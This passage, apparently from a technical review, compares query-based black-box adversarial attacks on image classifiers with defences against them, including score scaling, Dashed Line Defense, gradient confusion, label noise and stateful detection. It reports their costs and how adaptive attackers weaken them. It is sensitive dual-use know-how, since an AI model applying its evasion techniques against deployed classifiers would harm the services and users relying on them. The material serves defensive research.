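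| Sign-OPT | No | 8.79 | 16.28 | 9.90 | 19.95 |
| ARS-OPT | No | 9.30 | 12.69 | 7.21 | 6.96 |
| ARS-OPT-S | Yes | 3.92 | 7.38 | 3.99 | 3.79 |

ARS-OPT, which uses momentum, beat Sign-OPT in three of the four tests, with the largest gain in targeted attacks on Swin. It did slightly worse in untargeted attacks on Inception-v4. Searching fewer directions helped in every test. ARS-OPT-S, which draws its random directions from a 56 × 56 grid, cut the distance by 42% to 58%.

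QEBA applies the same change to HopSkipJump. Interpolating between its results suggests that, in untargeted attacks on Inception-v4, it needed about 2,800 queries to match the distance HopSkipJump reached after 10,000. It also ended that test with a slightly smaller distance than ARS-OPT-S, even though it doesn't use momentum.

### Help from a surrogate model

An attacker can use a surrogate model's gradient to choose a search direction before sending any queries. In an image with 268,203 values, a random direction has an average squared cosine of 1/268,203 with the true gradient. A surrogate gradient with a cosine of 0.1 has a squared cosine of 0.01, which would take about 2,700 random directions to match.

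SQBA, published in 2024, combines a surrogate's gradients with HopSkipJump's own estimates. In the untargeted Inception-v4 test, it reached a mean L2 distance of 19.03 after 2,000 queries. HopSkipJump took almost 6,000 queries to get as close. PARS-OPT, the version of ARS-OPT that uses surrogates, reached 9.91 after 2,000 queries with two surrogates, a smaller distance than HopSkipJump reached after 10,000.

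How much a surrogate helps depends on how well it matches the target. In untargeted attacks on Swin, Prior-OPT, which adds surrogates to Sign-OPT, reached a distance of 9.62 from the original image with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, hardly better than Sign-OPT's 9.90. Adding a second surrogate, ConViT, which is a vision transformer like Swin, reduced the distance to 4.90. Surrogates can also make the result of a long attack worse. In targeted attacks on Inception-v4, adding two surrogates to ARS-OPT-S gave a smaller distance after 2,000 queries but a larger one after 20,000, at 8.33 compared with 7.38 without them.

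BlackboxBench ranks surrogate-assisted attacks first in both of its categories, with MCG leading the score-based attacks and CISA the label-only ones. These attacks run much of their search on the surrogate, where queries aren't counted, so their low query counts don't show that they search better than SimBA, NES or HopSkipJump, which use no surrogate. In the test by Suya and colleagues described earlier, surrogates cut the Square Attack's queries about twentyfold without changing its underlying search. Suitable surrogates for ImageNet are easy to download, but an attacker facing a private medical classifier might have none.

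*Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Khine, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a different helper, an autoencoder, which compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds it. The attacker estimates the boundary's direction with HopSkipJump-style probes in the code, then searches along a semicircle, much as SurFree does. The attacker adds only the difference between the altered and unaltered reconstructions to the original image, so most of the reconstruction errors cancel out. The autoencoder gives the attacker prior knowledge of what natural images look like, though it doesn't imitate the target classifier.

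Khine and colleagues tested the attack on 200 images per classifier. In untargeted attacks on ResNet-50, its mean L2 distance after 1,000 queries was 7.3, while HopSkipJump's was 29.0. HopSkipJump would have needed about 6,000 queries to match it. On VGG16 the advantage didn't last, and after 10,000 queries HopSkipJump had the smaller distance, 2.55 against 3.08.

Khine and colleagues ran the HopSkipJump baseline themselves, as the inventors of the other new attacks did. It performed worse than in the original 2019 experiments, with a median distance on ResNet-50 after 5,000 queries of 5.84 rather than 2.30. Different images or a differently trained ResNet-50 could explain the gap. Their own attack had a median of 1.99, about a third of what they measured for HopSkipJump but only slightly below the 2019 figure.

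## Which defences stop these attacks, and at what cost?

None of the defences below reliably stops all three attacks. Adversarial training makes each of them harder, but it lowers the classifier's accuracy and takes more computing time. Altering the scores hinders NES and SimBA with little or no loss of accuracy, but barely affects HopSkipJump. Randomising the labels defeats HopSkipJump only until the attacker allows for the noise. Detecting an attack from its queries could work against all three, but it might flag innocent customers.

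| Defence | What it disturbs | Attacks affected | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | The distance to the decision boundary | All three | Retraining; lower accuracy on ordinary images |
| Altered scores | NES's score differences; SimBA's test of each step | NES and SimBA | Less reliable confidence scores |
| Randomised labels | HopSkipJump's search for the boundary | HopSkipJump, until it adapts | Some wrong answers |
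| Detection across queries | The submission of many similar images | Any attack that needs many queries | False alarms; storage of past queries |

### Moving the boundary away

In adversarial training, the developer trains the classifier on adversarial examples with their correct labels, which pushes the decision boundary away from ordinary images. As a rough estimate from the linear models used earlier, doubling the boundary's distance from an image means NES needs about twice as many queries to reach it. SimBA and HopSkipJump need about four times as many to finish at the same L2 distance as before. If no wrong label remains within the attacker's distance limit, the attack fails regardless of the number of queries.

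Chen, Jordan and Wainwright tested HopSkipJump against an adversarially trained MNIST classifier in 2019. With 50,000 queries and an L∞ limit of 0.3, it succeeded on 11.0% of images, while a white-box attack succeeded on 7.4%. They also tested defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the first one's scores and mainly hides the gradient. This did not stop HopSkipJump, which never reads the gradient. It succeeded 99% of the time with the same limit and number of queries.

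MNIST is unusually easy to defend, so BlackboxBench's three adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers are a more realistic test. Interpreting their results requires knowing the perturbation limits used in training. The benchmark's usual L∞ limit of 0.03 is just within the 8/255 used to train one classifier, but nearly eight times the 1/255 used for another. An attack that beats the second classifier at 0.03 is therefore using perturbations far larger than those covered by its training.

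According to *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026), adversarial training requires heavy computation, lowers accuracy on unaltered images and risks overfitting to the attacks used in training. It also requires access to the model and its training data, which a company that licenses someone else's classifier may not have. The defences in the next two subsections leave the classifier as it is and change only the scores it returns.

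### Scaling the scores at random

A network first computes a raw number for each label, called a logit, and then converts the logits into scores. Random Logit Scaling multiplies all the logits by a random number m, drawn afresh for each query. If two labels originally had scores p₁ and p₂, the ratio of their new scores is

(p₁/p₂)^m

Because m is positive, it never changes the ranking of the labels. Suppose the true scores are 0.70 for "husky", 0.20 for "wolf" and 0.10 for a third label, so the margin ("wolf" minus "husky") is −0.50. For the same image, the margin becomes −0.83 with m = 2 and −0.24 with m = ½.

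Giving each image its own multiplier undoes the pairing in NES, because the starting score no longer cancels. In SimBA, an unusually small multiplier can make a useless step look like a large improvement. The attacker then compares later steps with that misleadingly low score, so even useful ones look worse.

Dashtbani and colleagues tested the defence on 1,000 ImageNet images with ResNet-50, an L∞ limit of 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries. They did not test SimBA. The closest attack they tested is the Square Attack, which also accepts or rejects one change at a time. Bandit is the attack from *Prior Convictions*, and SignHunter estimates only the signs of the gradient's components.

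| Attack | Success, no defence | Success, m from 0.5 to 10 | Success, m from 0.5 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 99.3% | 57.8% | 56.9% |
| Square Attack | 100% | 59.6% | 48.5% |
| Bandit | 99.6% | 54.2% | 27.5% |
| SignHunter | 100% | 24.5% | 21.4% |

NES was also hard to stop on CIFAR-10, where it succeeded more often than the other four attacks on all three defended classifiers. One likely reason is that NES never stores a misleading score, so its errors partly average out over many steps. The protection also depends on the distance limit. When Dashtbani and colleagues doubled the limit to 0.1, the Square Attack succeeded on 87% to 94% of ImageNet images despite the defence.

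Against the undefended classifier, NES took a mean of 1,406 queries, or about 1,470 per success when failures are counted at the full query budget. This is below the earlier estimate of 1,900 for SimBA, though NES had an L∞ limit and so could make much larger changes in L2 distance. The step size was half that of the 2018 experiment, which supports the suspicion that unsuitable settings caused NES's poor untargeted result in the SimBA paper.

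The defence does not reduce accuracy, but it makes the scores less trustworthy. Dashtbani and colleagues measured the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between a classifier's confidence and how often it is right. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, this error rose from 2.7% to 4.0% with the narrower range of multipliers and to 4.5% with the wider one.

The second figure offers little reassurance, because a classifier that is right 95.5% of the time would also have a calibration error of 4.5% if it reported 100% confidence in every answer. With multipliers up to 1,000, an ordinary user seems to learn little more from the scores than from the label. On an ImageNet classifier with 76% accuracy, the same behaviour would produce a calibration error of about 24%.

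### Scores that mislead in a fixed way

Averaging repeated answers can reduce random noise, so two other defences from 2026 alter the scores by rules that need no randomness. *Dashed Line Defense* changes the correct label's lead over the runner-up. It divides the possible leads into intervals of length τ and each interval into narrow bands. If b is the start of the interval and f is how far through it the true lead lies, from 0 to 1, the reported lead is one of

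- upper branch: b + τ[h + (1 − h)f]
- lower branch: b + τh(1 − f)

where h is a constant. Neighbouring bands use different branches. On the upper branch, a smaller true lead gives a smaller reported lead. On the lower branch, it gives a larger one.

With the paper's settings of τ = 6 and h = 0.3, an attacker who starts from a true lead of 3.0 and tries three better images would see this:

| True lead | Reported lead | Decision |
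|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 3.90 | Start |
| 2.4 | 1.08 | Accept |
| 1.8 | 3.06 | Reject |
| 1.2 | 1.44 | Reject |

The last image has half the true lead of the accepted one, but the attacker discards it. NES would have a related problem, because the slopes it measures within a lower band point the wrong way.

The tests used only the Square Attack, with 1,000 ImageNet images, an L∞ limit of 0.05 and 2,500 queries. The defence reduced the attack's success rate from 98.4% to 27.7% on a WideResNet-50, and from 84.9% to 9.0% on MaxViT-T, a vision transformer. It doesn't change the predicted labels and adds negligible computation.

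The paper also proves a bound for a randomised version of the defence. If one step can change the true lead by at most c, the initial lead is at least τ, and the upper branch has probability p, an ordinary accept-or-reject attack succeeds with probability at most

p^⌊(τ − c)/c⌋

however many queries it makes. With p = ½ and τ = 6, this is 25% for c = 2 but only 0.05% for c = 0.5. Attacks that take small steps should therefore suffer most. SimBA's steps are usually much smaller in effect than the Square Attack's, so the defence may work better against SimBA than these tests suggest, but that needs an experiment.

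*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* uses the classifier's own gradient to choose the false scores. For each query, the defence looks for scores that keep the same top label and stay fairly close to the truth, but whose slopes point the attacker away from the true gradient. The tests allowed 1,000 queries and an L∞ limit of 0.05, and left out both NES and SimBA:

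| Dataset and classifier | Attack | No defence | Gradient confusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Square Attack | 99.4% | 30.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | SignHunter | 99.0% | 14.5% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Bandit | 87.1% | 35.7% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | Square Attack | 97.9% | 33.8% |

The average angle between the false and true gradient directions was only 25 to 28 degrees on ten CIFAR-10 images, so the defence doesn't reverse the gradient. The paper's theorem implies that, ignoring curvature, an angle of 28 degrees makes an accept-or-reject attacker misjudge about 16% of steps. That alone seems too few to explain such a large fall in success. Attacks also seem either to succeed almost at once or to get stuck, which may help explain the fall. On CIFAR-10, the Square Attack's successes took an average of 11 queries, compared with 112 without the defence.

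Gradient confusion does not reduce accuracy, but it adds about 15% to the computing time and distorts the scores more than the other defences do. On ImageNet, the changes to an image's scores added up to 0.58 on average, compared with 0.33 for Random Logit Scaling. The 0.58 average is above the defence's stated limit of 0.5, probably because the defence rescales the scores after applying the limit. The top label could lose 0.29 and the other labels gain it, which is a serious error for a customer who acts only on confident answers.

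### An attacker can ignore the scores

All three score-altering defences keep the predicted label, so HopSkipJump receives the same answers as it would from an undefended model. Dashtbani and colleagues accept this limitation because label-only attacks need thousands of queries while the best score-based ones need dozens. That gap has narrowed. By the earlier estimates, HopSkipJump needs only about two to four times as many queries as SimBA, and newer label-only attacks such as DPAttack often need only dozens.

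An attacker who finds the scores unreliable can switch to a label-only attack. For untargeted attacks, altering the scores therefore raises the number of queries needed only to what the best label-only attack requires, which may be a small increase. The protection is greater against targeted attacks, where the estimated query count for HopSkipJump was 4.5 times the median for NES. A service could get the same protection by returning only labels, so altering the scores makes sense only if customers still find them useful.

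### Randomising the labels

To disrupt HopSkipJump, a defence has to make the labels themselves unreliable, for example by adding random noise to each submitted image before classifying it. HopSkipJump's binary search for the decision boundary is very sensitive to this noise. Suppose the boundary lies 30% of the way from the original image to the current one. The classifier should mislabel the midpoint, but the noise happens to make it return the correct label. The attacker then discards the half that contains the boundary. Every later query falls in the wrong-label region, so the search ends at the midpoint, far from the boundary, where the attack's probes reveal almost nothing about the boundary's direction.

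An ImageNet search takes 26 queries. If each answer has a 5% chance of being wrong, all 26 are right only 26% of the time, and at 10% this falls to 6%. The errors also weaken the estimate of the boundary's direction. If a share ν of the probes return the opposite answer, the useful part of the estimate shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2ν, so the attacker needs

1/(1 − 2ν)²

times as many probes for the same accuracy. That is 23% more at 5% noise and 56% more at 10%.

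PopSkipJump, the noise-aware version by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, deals with both problems. It replaces the binary search with one that keeps a probability for each possible position of the boundary and chooses the most informative query next. The search also estimates the noise level, which the attacker uses to calculate the number of probes. The table gives results on MNIST, with each attack's number of queries relative to PopSkipJump's at the same noise level.

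| Wrong answers | PopSkipJump: median distance | HopSkipJump: median distance (queries) | HopSkipJump, majority of three answers: median distance (queries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.006 | 0.006 (0.90) | 0.005 (2.70) |
| 5% | 0.006 | 0.022 (0.74) | 0.007 (2.35) |
| 10% | 0.006 | 0.036 (0.73) | 0.013 (2.27) |

When 10% of the classifier's answers were wrong, HopSkipJump's final image was six times as far from the original image as it was without noise. PopSkipJump matched the noise-free distance with about 1.4 times as many queries as HopSkipJump. Sending each query three times and taking the majority answer used more queries than PopSkipJump and was less accurate.

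A defender could add more noise, but the labels would become much less reliable. According to the formula, forcing an attacker to use 100 times as many queries per probe requires ν = 45%, which makes labels near the boundary almost random. Noise that affects only images near the boundary would leave most customers' results unchanged, but Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested several published randomised defences and concluded that they add almost no protection against label-only attacks.

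Adding noise to the image does little to stop NES either. In Dashtbani and colleagues' ImageNet test, the weaker of two noise levels lowered NES's success rate only from 99.3% to 97.0% and reduced accuracy by 0.9 percentage points. The stronger level lowered the success rate to 83.8% and reduced accuracy by 2.1 points.

### Detecting an attack from its queries

All three attacks submit long runs of nearly identical images, which few ordinary customers do. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, use this to recognise an attack in progress. Their system has two phases:

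1. It compares small patches of each new image with patches from earlier queries and groups similar images together.
2. Once a group has at least 15 images, it tests whether their scores depend on the scores before them.

The second phase checks whether the scores follow a trend, because innocent images can be similar too. Frames from a security camera share a background, for example, but their scores shouldn't follow a trend. An attacker chooses each image based on earlier answers, so the scores tend to drift. The check also works when the service returns only labels, because the defender still has the scores.

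Lee and colleagues tested the detection system against HopSkipJump, a variant of it, SimBA, the Boundary Attack and the Square Attack, with 20 query sequences for each. They mixed the first 50 queries of each sequence with 5,000 unrelated images and 2,000 camera stills. The system identified an attack within an average of 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet. It flagged all the queries from HopSkipJump and SimBA on both datasets. They did not test NES, but its noisy copies are also nearly identical.

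These numbers are small compared with the attacks' query budgets. SimBA's median untargeted attack on ImageNet took 944 queries, so the system would flag it after about 5% of them. HopSkipJump needs 126 queries for its first search and gradient estimate, so the system would detect it before its first step. A single NES estimate takes 50 queries. The fastest newer attacks need far fewer queries in total. The Square Attack averaged 74 on an undefended ResNet-50 in Dashtbani and colleagues' test, and DPAttack's median of 39 is below the average number needed for detection on ImageNet.

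In this test, Lee and colleagues define the false-positive rate as the share of flagged queries that were innocent, not the share of innocent queries that were flagged. This rate was zero on CIFAR-10 and averaged 6% on ImageNet, with 4% for HopSkipJump, 7% for SimBA and 9% for the Boundary Attack. Blacklight, an older system that relies on similarity alone, averaged 42% on ImageNet with its default settings. Tuning brought that to zero, but Blacklight then caught only 54% of the attack queries.

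This kind of share depends on how common attacks are. A 6% share means about three false alarms if each test mixed one 50-query attack with the 7,000 innocent images, and about 64 if it mixed in all 20 attacks at once. At those rates, a service that receives a million innocent queries a day would have roughly 450 to 9,000 false alarms a day, many more than the number of attack queries if attacks are rare. In a separate test on whole sequences, Lee and colleagues had no false alarms among 300 innocent sequences of 50 queries each, including camera stills and noisy copies of one image. This is encouraging, but 300 sequences is a small sample for a busy service.

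### Tests against attacks that adapt

A defence can do well against existing attacks simply because their inventors never had it in mind. An attacker who knows about the defence may change the attack to suit. Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), a 2022 defence that reshapes the scores in a regular pattern, is a clear example. *Dashed Line Defense* tests two versions of AAA against both the ordinary Square Attack and several adapted ones, with these success rates on WideResNet-50:

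| Defence | Ordinary attack | Most successful attack tested |
|---|---|---|
| AAA, linear version | 26.6% | 77.8% |
| AAA, sine version | 47.6% | 63.2% |
| Dashed Line Defense | 27.7% | 39.1% |

If tested only against the ordinary attack, the linear version of AAA would look like the best of the three. Dashtbani and colleagues found the same weakness independently. On CIFAR-10, their adaptation raised the Square Attack's success rate against the sine version from 45.8% to 81.4%. Successful adapted attacks took an average of 2,946 queries, compared with 115 for the ordinary attack, so even a defence that often fails can greatly increase the number of queries an attack needs.

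Random Logit Scaling is also less effective when the attacker averages many outputs for the same image. On CIFAR-10, with the narrower range of multipliers, the Square Attack's success rate was 40% with one output per image, 55% with ten and 74% with 100. Dashtbani and colleagues say that the defence has no certified guarantee, and that an attacker could remove the effect of the randomness by repeating queries enough times.

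The evidence for gradient confusion is weaker on this point. The paper reports a worst-case attack success rate of 30.1% on ViT-B/16, the higher of the rates for two adapted versions of the Square Attack. But the ordinary Square Attack succeeded on 33.8% of images with the same classifier, so the true worst case is at least that high. One adapted version was designed to counter randomness and the other to counter AAA, so gradient confusion has not yet been tested against an attack designed specifically to defeat it.
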